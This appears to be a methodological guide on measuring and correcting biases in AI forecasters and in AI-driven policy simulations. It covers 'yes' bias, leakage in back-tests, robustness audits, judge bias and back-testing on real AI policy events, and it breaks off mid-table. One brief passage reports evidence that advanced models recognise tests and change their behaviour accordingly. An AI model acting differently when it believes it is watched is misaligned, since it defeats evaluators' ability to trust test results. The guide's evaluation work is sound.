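*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) reported that models lean toward "yes". Probabilities from twelve models averaged above 50% on questions that resolved "yes" and "no" almost equally often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found the same lean on 568 Metaculus questions. On average, Claude Sonnet overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14. All three are now old models.

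A model can have a positive signed error without preferring "yes". If 35% of a set of events happen and a model answers 50% every time, its signed error is +15 points. Schoenegger and colleagues' result is the clearer evidence of a preference for "yes" because their questions were split evenly between "yes" and "no" outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama also asked the reverse question, which helps distinguish such a preference from always answering 50%, since a model that does the latter gives two answers that add up to 100%.

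Spiro also found that the three models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and concluded that they work almost like a single forecaster. Some of this correlation is automatic, because each model's error is its probability minus the same outcome. If half of the events happened and two forecasters picked probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would correlate at 0.86. All three models erred in the same direction, which is better evidence that averaging them wouldn't remove the slant.

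Newer models don't all lean the same way. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 leaned slightly toward "yes", getting 64% of questions right when the answer was "yes" and 40% when it was "no". GPT-4o leaned strongly toward "no", getting 19% and 77% right, although it had leaned toward "yes" in Spiro's test. The direction therefore depends on the questions as well as the model.

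Results are more consistent for rare events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had 24 models forecast events in computer games, which, unlike real events, can be replayed. They saved a game, gave the models a written report on it, and replayed it 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster happened in 15 replays, its true probability was 1.5%.

In a city-building game, rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Every model overestimated the probabilities, but more capable models did so less. Any imperfect forecaster would show some of this bias, because the researchers picked these events for their low probability, and a forecast for a 1.5% event has much more room to be too high than too low. The models also ran at low reasoning settings where possible. Even so, an analyst who asks about a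 long list of unlikely crises after the law passes should expect the sum of the forecast probabilities to be too high.

The same models underestimated other things. In Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, all 24 gave forecasts that were too low on average for events with a probability between 5% and 95%. They also underestimated growth. Results should exceed a 75th-percentile forecast about 25% of the time, but in Freeciv they exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 56% of the time at 150 turns. Lee and colleagues found a rate of 82% at 20 weeks for historical US measles cases. A model could similarly underestimate the number of AI incidents or license applications three years from now, while exaggerating the chance of each separate crisis.

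Overconfidence is another common error. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 points for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. But a bot using GPT-5.2 with high reasoning came third among Metaculus's 65 in-house bots this spring, so how a system uses a model may matter as much as which model it uses.

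Those bots received summaries of the news and had to write down what would happen if nothing changed. Their prompt also included the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". A prompt printed in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) contains a similar warning that news coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen. Both instructions would be sensible for a bill that newspapers discuss every day but the legislature never votes on. However, they could make a forecast too low in the week before a vote that the government is sure to win.

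### Forecasts that contradict each other

An analyst can find some errors before the outcomes are known, because the probabilities of related events must be consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes an example about AI policy. One question is whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, another is whether Canada will implement a national AI policy by then, and a third is whether both will happen. If a model answers 30% to the first and 60% to the second, any answer above 30% to the third is inconsistent with its first.

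A similar check works for the licensing law. Suppose a model gives the law a 40% chance of passing, and puts the chance of a serious accident at 10% if the law passes and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance of an accident must then be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. If the model answers 25% when asked directly for the overall chance, at least one of its four numbers is wrong.

Current models pass some of these checks more easily than others. Cho and Koshiyama found that five models rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in only 0% to 10% of cases. But when successive versions of a scenario contained stronger evidence for an outcome, the models' probabilities moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. A simulation in which opposition to the law grows each week could therefore give the law a better chance in the third week than in the second, even if nothing else had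 changed.

A forecast can pass every consistency check and still be inaccurate. For example, a model that puts the chance of any accident at zero, with or without the law, is consistent.

### Leakage and other traps

The best test of a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. Since this can take years, researchers often use back-tests, in which the model forecasts events that have already happened. The score overstates the model's skill if the answer has leaked to the model, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this can happen.

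The choice of questions in a back-test can reveal their answers. If someone in 2025 tests a forecaster by asking, as if in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the person asking must already know the answer. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the forecaster could deduce that the answer is "no". If a back-test includes only settled questions, it can include "Will the country license AI models before 2035?" only if the answer is "yes", since a "no" could not be settled until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found such shortcuts in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't.

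Search engines also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, and the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Pages also change after their stated date. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October.

A model's training data may extend beyond its official cutoff. GPT-4o normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, after its stated cutoff of October. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the exact date. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because the press was already expecting a visit. The release date is a safer limit on what the model could have learned, if neither the model nor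 the instructions that come with it have been updated since. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that restricting a model to old documents doesn't remove what it learned in training.

Spiro's data give a rough idea of how much this can matter. Spiro treats 27% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Without those questions, Claude's Brier score worsened from 0.161 to 0.212. The removed questions included easy ones, but the human forecasters' score worsened much less without them, from 0.084 to 0.100.

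Even without leakage, the wrong model can rank first by luck. Many questions about a country's AI policy may depend on whether the government survives the next election. A model whose answers all assume it will survive scores very well if the government wins and very badly if it loses. A better-calibrated model that allows for both results gets a middling score either way. In a comparison of 50 models, the top scorer is likely to be one whose answers all assumed the result that happened, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

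### Why a good forecaster can be a poor simulator

A forecast of whether the law will reduce accidents covers every way that could happen, while a simulated story covers only one. Suppose the story has eight steps, from the committee vote to the first inspection, and each is the most likely outcome at that point, with a 70% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. A reader who finds every step convincing may think the ending is likely, even though the story as a whole will probably not come true.

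The steps in a real story are usually connected. If the first has a 70% chance and each of the other seven has a 90% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.7 × 0.9⁷, or about 33%. An analyst therefore can't calculate the chance of an ending by multiplying the average chance of each step.

Running many stories and counting the endings is better, but it has two problems. First, a game master that always writes the most likely next step will produce the same ending every time, so a story with a 6% chance will seem certain. Second, small errors multiply across steps, which doesn't happen in a single forecast. If the game master gives each of the eight independent steps an 80% chance instead of 70%, the full sequence happens in 17% of runs instead of 6%, almost three times as often.

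Pham and Cunningham reported in 2024 that ChatGPT predicted events such as Oscar winners more accurately when they asked for a story set in the future than when they asked directly. This may be because the model tended to avoid making predictions when asked directly, but not when writing fiction. However, in a later test, reported in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models received the same news articles with both kinds of prompt and forecast worse with the narrative one.

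Stories can still be a useful step toward a forecast. With the Metaculus prompt, the model writes a brief scenario that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no" before giving a probability. This makes it consider both outcomes, whereas a game master develops only one. An analyst could do the same at important points in a simulation, by asking a separate forecaster for the probability that the law survives a court challenge and comparing it with how often the law survives in the stories.

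Skill at forecasting real events seems related to skill at forecasting invented worlds, but not reliably. Models' rankings in *ForecastBench-Sim* correlated at 0.90 with their rankings in Metaculus's tournaments but at only 0.37 with their rankings on ForecastBench. In Freeciv, none of the 24 models did as well on the 5%–95% events as a simple average of how often similar events happened in other games. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models had not seen those other games. But a model would be in a similar position if a ministry asked it about an imaginary country with a new kind of regulator and gave it no record of how comparable regulators have behaved.

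### Forecasts that depend on the law passing

The ministry's most important question is how likely a serious AI accident would be in the year after the law passed. Forecasts that are conditional on a law passing are difficult to check because most proposed laws fail. If 10 of 100 AI bills pass, the forecasts for what would have happened had the other 90 passed can never be scored. The 10 that pass may also be unusual, for example because they were popular or weak, so a model that is accurate on them may not be accurate on the rest.

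Even when a law passes, the answer may not show its effect. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may then stay bad, although voting for that party didn't cause it. AI laws could have the same problem, since legislatures are more likely to act when the danger is obvious. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out risky or fairly safe, and that the law cuts accidents by a tenth in both cases:

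| | Chance that the law passes | Accident without the law | Accident with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is risky | 60% | 40% | 36% |
| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 10% | 9% |

In 100 such futures, the law passes in 40, of which 30 are risky, and an accident happens in about 12 of the 40 (29%). It fails in 60, of which 20 are risky, and an accident happens in 12 of the 60 (20%). A perfect forecaster would therefore give an accident a 29% chance if the law passes and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The law actually prevents some accidents, but the ministry might conclude from these forecasts that it causes them.

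To avoid this, the analyst should ask about the same future with and without the law, holding the level of risk constant. Alexander suggests having an AI forecast every combination of the relevant background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast, but a model can do it with little compute. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

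About a year ago, models were clearly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, according to a Forecasting Research Institute test that Alexander describes. The experts Alexander consulted think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on conditional forecasts, and they expect better measurements in a few months.

The institute's games already provide some evidence, because the researchers can replay a game with and without a change. In Freeciv, they told the models one fact about the future and asked them to revise an earlier forecast. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often revised by the wrong amount, and on average their new forecasts were no more accurate than if they had ignored the fact.

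The models did better when the researchers introduced a vaccine into a simulated epidemic. All 23 were more accurate than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. However, the prompt stated both the vaccine's effect, a 95% reduction in the chance of infection per exposure, and the share of the population that received it. A law comes with no such figures, so a model has to estimate how many companies will comply and how much difference their compliance will make.

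Real events can't be replayed, so the nearest substitute is a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the policy, as in the Weibo study. The answers treated as correct are then estimates too. *No Note Is an Island* set its 20% threshold for a "stable" result after looking at how it would divide the answers, and a different threshold would have changed some of them.

A ministry that can't wait for any of this can add conditional questions that resolve soon. For example, it could ask whether the full legislature will vote by June if the committee approves the bill in March. Good answers would show that the model can predict what the legislature will do, but would be little evidence that it can predict how many accidents the law will prevent.

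## Designing a test of your own simulation

The size of a slant, and sometimes its direction, changes with the model, the prompt and the subject. Published studies can therefore tell an analyst what to look for, but measuring the slant in a particular simulation takes an experiment on that simulation. Suppose the ministry suspects that its simulated AI accidents end too badly. It can test this in six steps:

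1. Write down the suspected slant and its direction, for example: "Simulated AI accidents lead to a death, a mass protest or a national ban more often than similar real accidents do."
2. Choose the reference data. Records of real accidents are best here, followed by games that people have played. Without a reference, the test can show that the simulation contradicts itself, but usually not which of its answers is wrong.
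3. Fix the scoring before the first run, including what counts as a severe ending and what happens to unusable output. The scoring should also be able to reveal the opposite error, such as endings that are too tidy.
4. Change one thing at a time and keep everything else the same.
5. Run each version many times, on many scenarios.
6. Repeat the test with models from several companies.

### Fixing the plan before the first run

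An analyst who dislikes a result can change the prompt and get a new one within a minute, and with enough attempts can get almost any result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 versions of one experiment, which varied such things as the model, the prompt and the treatment of extreme answers, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as proof that the finding was general. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) suggests that choices like these may partly explain why studies disagree about how well models simulate people.

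The standard protection is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting any data. In Vaccaro's template, researchers give the exact model version and access date, the settings, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome and the statistical test. They also state how they will handle unusable replies, because dropping them, retrying them or counting them as a separate category can each change the result. If a model will score the output, they include that model's version and prompt too. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A ministry that can't publish its plan could leave a dated copy with someone outside the team.

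Some economists doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that it matters because the low cost makes it easy to search for a convenient result. A dishonest researcher can still search first and register only the version that worked, and the disclosure rule makes this riskier without preventing it. Any single registered prompt is also an arbitrary choice, so Vaccaro recommends registering a set of prompts and models, along with a rule for combining their results, and reporting all of them. This suits the ministry, which cannot know which of ten reasonable prompts is the right one.

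### What to vary

Each change in the table below helps to separate one possible cause of a slant from the others.

| What to change | Example | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The system failed" or "The system stopped obeying" | The model is responding to tone, since the facts are the same |
| Order of facts | Put the injury before or after the company's apology | Position in the prompt affects the result |
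| Persona detail | No persona, then age and party, then a full biography | The persona adds a stereotype, or the model's own default shows through when the persona is thin |
| Answer menu | Add "wait" and "none of the above" | The menu was forcing players to act |
| Game master | Replace the model with a person or a fixed table of odds | The referee, not the players, was adding the drama |
| Model | Use one from another company | The slant comes from one model's training |
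| Length of play | Stop after 3, 6 or 12 turns, without announcing the end | Small errors build up from turn to turn |

Suppose 50% of games end in a severe outcome when a model referees, and 30% do when a person referees the same model players. The choice of referee then accounts for 20 percentage points. Human game masters have biases too, so the 30% figure isn't necessarily right.

Even prompt changes that seem trivial are worth testing. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two simulated players choose between cooperating and betraying each other for ten rounds. Both had a strategic persona that wanted the highest payoff. When the persona was written as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, GPT-5.2's players cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The largest gap between formats was about as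 big for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. An analyst who had tried only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format doesn't matter. Changing how the prompt displayed the game's history had little effect on GPT-5.2.

Ye and colleagues call this kind of check a robustness audit. The analyst states a claim, lists the design choices that could affect it, and decides in advance how to judge whether the claim still holds when those choices change. The analyst then reports which changes it held under. They want the most thorough audits for simulations that evaluate policies, because readers may take the results as predictions.

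A simulation's result can change for reasons that also apply to society. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 users, each with a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. When users started with slightly more neighbors who shared their opinion, the share of interactions between like-minded users rose from 46% to 54%. The same would probably happen on a real network, so this change only limits where a claim about echo chambers applies. But no feature of society corresponds to the choice between a paragraph and a bulleted list, so if that choice changes the conclusion, the conclusion is about the software. The audit therefore has four possible verdicts: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive and inconclusive.

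A robust result can still be wrong, because every version of the simulation may share the same bias. Changing one thing at a time can also miss problems that appear only when changes are combined, such as a persona format that matters only when the menu of options is short. After testing the changes separately, the analyst should test some random combinations.

### The technology swap

An analyst can test whether a slant is specific to AI by simulating reactions to the same policy for AI and for another technology. For example, the analyst could simulate reactions to a rule that companies need a license before selling AI products, and to the same rule for gene-editing products.

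| | Simulated support | Real support | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for AI systems | 82% | 68% | +14 |
| License for gene-editing products | 75% | 71% | +4 |
| Difference | +7 | −3 | +10 |

The AI-specific slant is the difference between the two errors:

(82 − 68) − (75 − 71) = 14 − 4 = 10 points

The simulation overstates support for the gene-editing license by 4 points and for the AI license by 14. The model may favor regulation in general, which would explain 4 points of each error, but the other 10 appear only when the product is AI. Comparing only the two simulated figures would put this AI-specific bias at 7 points, which is too low because real people support the AI license 3 points less than the gene-editing one.

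Each of the four estimates in this calculation adds noise. If each simulated figure comes from 174 independent answers and each real one from a random sample of 400 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point slant runs from about −1 to 21, so the true value could be zero. With 1,000 answers for each of the four figures, the interval runs from about 5 to 15.

The result also depends on the technology chosen for comparison. Self-driving cars would be a poor choice because they use AI. Nuclear power has appeared in polls for decades, so the results may be in a model's training data, and a smaller error would then reflect familiarity rather than a lack of slant. Using two or three technologies helps show whether the slant is specific to AI. If it is 10 points compared with gene editing but 1 point compared with commercial drones, the analyst can't yet conclude that it is.

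The swap is harder for accidents. The ministry could compare a hospital chatbot that gives patients the wrong dose with an infusion pump that does the same, keeping the number of injuries, company size and press coverage equal. Without records of how similar real accidents ended, it can calculate only the simulated difference. That difference equals the slant only if the two accidents would really have ended equally badly. They may not have, because regulators have long had procedures for recalling a faulty pump but may have to improvise for a chatbot.

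### Mirrored scenarios

A mirrored scenario reverses the part of the story that should determine the result. If the scenario passes a law, the mirror repeals it. Suppose passing the ministry's law reduces the share of simulated years with a serious accident from 50% to 30%, a change of −20 points. In a second set of runs, the law is already in force and the share is 40%. Repealing the law should increase the share, but in the simulation the share falls to 36%, a change of −4 points.

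The arithmetic is the same as for separating topic bias from agreement bias in simulated discussions. Half the difference between the two changes, (−20 + 4)/2 = −8, is the effect the model attributes to the law itself. Half their sum, (−20 − 4)/2 = −12, is the effect of announcing any reform at all. More than half of the law's apparent benefit therefore comes from the model's tendency to portray government announcements as successful. This split is approximate because it assumes that repeal would exactly undo the law, and companies might keep some of the safety staff they had hired.

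The mirrored version of an accident is an incident that harms nobody. Hogan and Brennen's example, in which a chess robot broke a child's finger, would become one in which the robot knocks over a rook. If 45% of simulations end severely after the injury and 40% do after the fallen rook, the incident hardly affects the ending, and the model or the format is producing most of the severe endings. Nobody expects a fallen chess piece to lead to a national ban, so the reference rate is close to zero and the test doesn't need survey data or accident records.

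A simulation can also understate society's reaction. To test for this, the ministry could start with an accident that kills several people and check whether the simulated company still settles the matter with only an apology and a training course.

### How many runs and how many scenarios

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference the ministry needs to detect. Suppose about half of all simulations end severely, and a 15-point difference between two versions would matter. The ministry wants to test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point difference. The number of runs for each version is then

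*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.15² ≈ 174

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 50% chance, and the 2 accounts for the noise in both versions.

Detecting a 5-point difference takes nine times as many runs as detecting a 15-point one, about 1,570 per version. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per version, which was more than enough to detect a 76-point gap in cooperation. If about half of runs end severely, 30 runs per version would reliably detect only differences of about 36 points or more. Some questions require four versions instead of two, such as whether a law improves simulated endings more for AI than for gene editing. Detecting a 15-point difference between the two improvements takes about 348 runs of each version.

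All of these runs could use one scenario, but then they would show only how the model continues that scenario. Suppose the ministry compares dramatic with mundane wording, and the true effect of the wording varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 12 points. It might be 25 points for a hospital chatbot and zero for a chess robot. If *k* is the number of scenarios and *m* the number of runs per version of each, the standard error of the average effect, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

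√(0.12²/*k* + 0.5/(*km*))

| Scenarios | Runs per version of each scenario | Total runs per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 174 | 13 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12 points |
| 20 | 9 | 180 | 6 points |

Increasing the runs of one scenario from 174 to 10,000 hardly helps, because the uncertainty about other scenarios remains. Spreading 180 runs over 20 scenarios cuts the standard error by more than half, but the scenarios have to be substantially different. If a model writes all 20, they may be close variations on the same story, so it is better to draw them from a register of real incidents.

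Survey simulations have the same problem. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used 1,271 simulated respondents but treated their sample size as 22, the number of questions they tested. Adding simulated respondents would not have shown how well the method works on other questions.

### Scoring the stories

Scorers agree more easily about events than about impressions, so "at least one person dies" and "the legislature votes on a ban" are better criteria than "the situation gets out of hand". Two people should score a sample of the stories separately, without knowing which version of the simulation produced them. Their raw agreement can be misleading because some of it may be due to chance. If each scorer rates half of the endings severe, they would agree on 50% of the stories by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects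 for this. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

People can't read thousands of stories, so analysts often have a language model, known as a model judge, score them. A judge doesn't always give the same answer twice. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked models to identify the parts of a prompt. Even though the parts were marked and the models were told to copy them, the overlap between answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. The ministry should have the judge score some stories several times to see how much its scores vary. It should also save every prompt and reply, because the models it uses may become unavailable. When the researchers checked in August, 10 of the 15 models named in their study were no longer available, so nobody could have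 repeated those parts exactly.

A judge can also create a slant that isn't in the stories. Suppose 40% of the endings are truly severe in both the AI stories and the gene-editing stories. The judge recognizes 90% of the severe endings in both sets but wrongly labels 20% of the mild AI endings as severe, compared with 10% of the mild gene-editing endings.

| | Truly severe | Severe endings the judge finds | Mild endings the judge calls severe | Total the judge reports |
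|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40% | 36% | 12% | 48% |
| Gene editing | 40% | 36% | 6% | 42% |

The judge's scores show a 6-point slant against AI when the stories contain none. Equal error rates in both sets would also distort the comparison. If the AI row's error rates applied to both technologies, a true difference of 15 points would appear as 10.5. To detect these problems, people should score a random sample from each version, and the analyst should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each. An overall accuracy figure would hide the difference between 20% and 10%.

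A judge model from a different company than the simulation's model may help, but different companies' models often make similar errors. Vaccaro notes that judges can also favor a text because of its position, so a judge comparing two stories should evaluate them in both orders.

The prompts for players and judges shouldn't mention the suspected slant. Researchers usually keep human participants unaware of exactly what a study is testing, since people who know may act differently. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that advanced models can recognize a test, infer its purpose and change their behavior. A player that recognizes a test of escalation may behave more peacefully than it would in the ministry's real exercise.

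### Back-testing on real AI policy events

The tests so far show a lot about how a simulation works, but the ministry also needs to know whether it predicts how real people and organizations react. Two events from this fall illustrate how to back-test those predictions.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it convinced a federal court of an imminent risk of disaster, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

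The other event is a proposal that Anthropic's chief executive made on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also limit the use of AI to build better AI and control the overall pace of progress.

#### Listing the actors

The analyst should list the actors before reading about their reactions. Stanciuc's article is about a backlash, so the outsiders it quotes are critics. A list drawn from it would show nearly universal opposition and leave out the congressional offices that received the draft, other AI companies and state officials. A better source is a record from before the leak, such as a list of everyone who had taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act since its introduction in July. People on that list who said nothing about the leaked draft stay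 on it, coded "no public response found", because a simulation in which everyone reacts exaggerates the controversy.

#### Coding the responses

On the November proposal, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI companies as begging for regulation, while *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Both descriptions are defensible because most of the companies' statements that week weren't about this proposal.

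| Event | Actor | Public response | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| November proposal | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Published their own plan for shared limits on AI's abilities | Related proposal |
| November proposal | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Endorsed the British prime minister's call for a pact on human control of AI | Related statement |
| November proposal | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Said in an interview that there is no way forward without regulation | Related statement |
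| November proposal | David Sacks, presidential adviser | Called the plan "regulatory capture" that startups can't afford | Opposes |
| Leaked bill | Charlie Bullock, LawAI | Warned that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks | Opposes |
| Leaked bill | Nathan Calvin, Encode | Said the draft made him "viscerally angry" | Opposes |
| Leaked bill | Anthropic | Promised to rewrite the wording on state laws | Concedes a point |

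None of the four responses to the November proposal counts as support if the code "supports" requires an endorsement of the proposal itself, but three do if any call for regulation is enough. An analyst who chose between these rules after running the simulation could make it look accurate or badly wrong. Two people should apply the rules to the original statements, not to a journalist's summary.

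The codes should also cover responses that the designer didn't expect. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had begun to see them as a political liability. The codes "supports", "opposes" and "proposes changes" don't describe a lawmaker who mainly wants the executives to stop talking. Partial concessions are just as easy to miss. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic was willing to fix details but not to acknowledge the draft's central problem. The code "concedes a point" fits that response better than "backs down".

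The leaked bill is a useful test because safety advocates objected to its details, while a simulation that relies on labels would probably predict that they welcomed a safety bill from a safety-focused company. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today.

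Suppose the analyst's list for the leaked bill has 12 actors. In this invented comparison, the simulated numbers are averages over many runs:

| | Support | Oppose | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actors | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated actors | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Signed error | +42 points | −17 points | −25 points |

The simulation makes the bill too popular and the actors too talkative. Before blaming the model, the analyst should compare the simulation with a simple baseline. For the November proposal, the baseline could be that everyone repeats their last position. If the simulation predicts reactions no better than this baseline, it has added nothing. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman agreed with an earlier version of the proposal within hours in September, and that Hassabis and Elon Musk backed its direction.

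The analyst also has to decide how long to wait for reactions. Public statements arrive within days, but laws take much longer. VandeHei and Allen note that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the September essay. For testing whether a simulated Congress acts too quickly, the September essay is therefore better than the November one, which is only days old.

#### Guarding against leakage

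As with forecasts, the safe choice is a model released before the event and not updated since, with web search off. An analyst can test a model released in early November on the November 30 proposal but not on the October leak. The analyst can also ask the model what happened after the draft leaked, without supplying the scenario. If it correctly names the critics, the test wouldn't be fair, but a model that can't name them may still have been trained on some of the coverage.

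The briefing can also leak the answer. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarizes the November proposal but also includes experts' predictions of how each party will respond. Stanciuc's headline contains the word "backlash". The briefing should therefore contain only the essay or draft bill and news from before its publication.

#### Choosing events without hindsight

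Both events are easy to think of because people reacted strongly to them. The same is true of other obvious candidates. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) covers a July letter from AI company employees, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours in September. A simulation that always predicts a strong reaction would score well on a back-test made up of such events.

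To avoid this, the analyst can write a selection rule that doesn't mention reactions. For example, the analyst could list every AI bill introduced in Congress between July and December and pick 50 at random. Most will probably have attracted little attention, and the simulation should be able to reproduce that.

#### Why two events prove nothing

Suppose the simulation overstates support for both the leaked bill and the November proposal. An unbiased simulation, whose errors are equally likely to go in either direction, would err in the same direction on both events half the time. The chance that all its errors go in the same direction falls below 5% only with at least six independent events (2 × 0.5⁶ is about 3%). A real slant rarely shows up in every event. If the simulation overstates support in 70% of events, the analyst needs roughly 50 events for an 80% chance of detecting the slant.

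These two events aren't independent either, since they happened six weeks apart and both concern the same company's ideas about the same kind of law. Coding 30 actors per event wouldn't give 60 separate tests, because the actors were responding to the same text and often to each other. The analyst can use the two events to find flaws in the coding rules before the real back-test, but should then leave them out of the results.

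### Predicting before the answers exist

Leakage is impossible if nobody knows the answers yet. Bafna and colleagues used this approach with the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of residents of the city and the surrounding county. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, using that person's background and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. The researchers registered its predictions on July 8, 2026, before the new survey began, and 1,161 residents later took part.

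The researchers tested whether the simulation ranked the questions correctly, for example from lowest to highest average answer. They measured this by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. To estimate the best score a simulation could be expected to reach, they also split the human respondents into two random halves and compared the halves.

| What the questions were ranked by | Simulation and people | Two halves of the people |
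|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation predicted well which questions would divide the city from the county. It failed on ideology, but conservatives and liberals differed so little on these local questions that even the two halves of the human sample barely agreed. Without the second column, a reader would blame the 0.08 entirely on the model.

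The simulation's percentages were inaccurate even though its ranking was good. The simulated answers differed significantly in distribution from the human ones on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. The simulated residents also knew too much. Only 4% were unfamiliar with a neighborhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents.

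Registration also exposed a mistake in the researchers' code, which had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions. After they corrected it, the correlation for employment rose from 0.43 to 0.57, enough to pass the threshold they had set in advance. Readers can see both figures because the original predictions were already on record. Six other questions repeated ones from 2025, and every simulated resident with a valid earlier answer gave it again. The researchers had kept these questions out of the main test, where they would have made the simulation look better than it was.

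The study covers one metropolitan area, one model and one prompt, a limitation that Bafna and colleagues acknowledge, citing Ye and colleagues' call for robustness audits. Most of the questions were about subjects like housing, transport and local businesses, so the results provide little evidence about opinions on an AI law. The method is easier to apply to AI policy, because any pollster who plans to ask new questions about AI could let the ministry register its simulated answers before the poll.

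The ministry can do the same with political events. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and the experts Stanton interviewed disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. The ministry could run its simulation of the new Congress now and register how often a bill passes, how many Republicans vote for it and how often the president vetoes it. This would be only one event, but the ministry could register predictions for dozens of bills by the end of 2027.

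## Correcting a known bias and reporting the result

If the ministry's tests show that its synthetic respondents overstate support for the licensing law by about 12 points, it can change how the model produces the answers, or keep the answers and correct the total.

| Correction | Error it can reduce | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | A lean that comes from the wording | A lean that comes from training |
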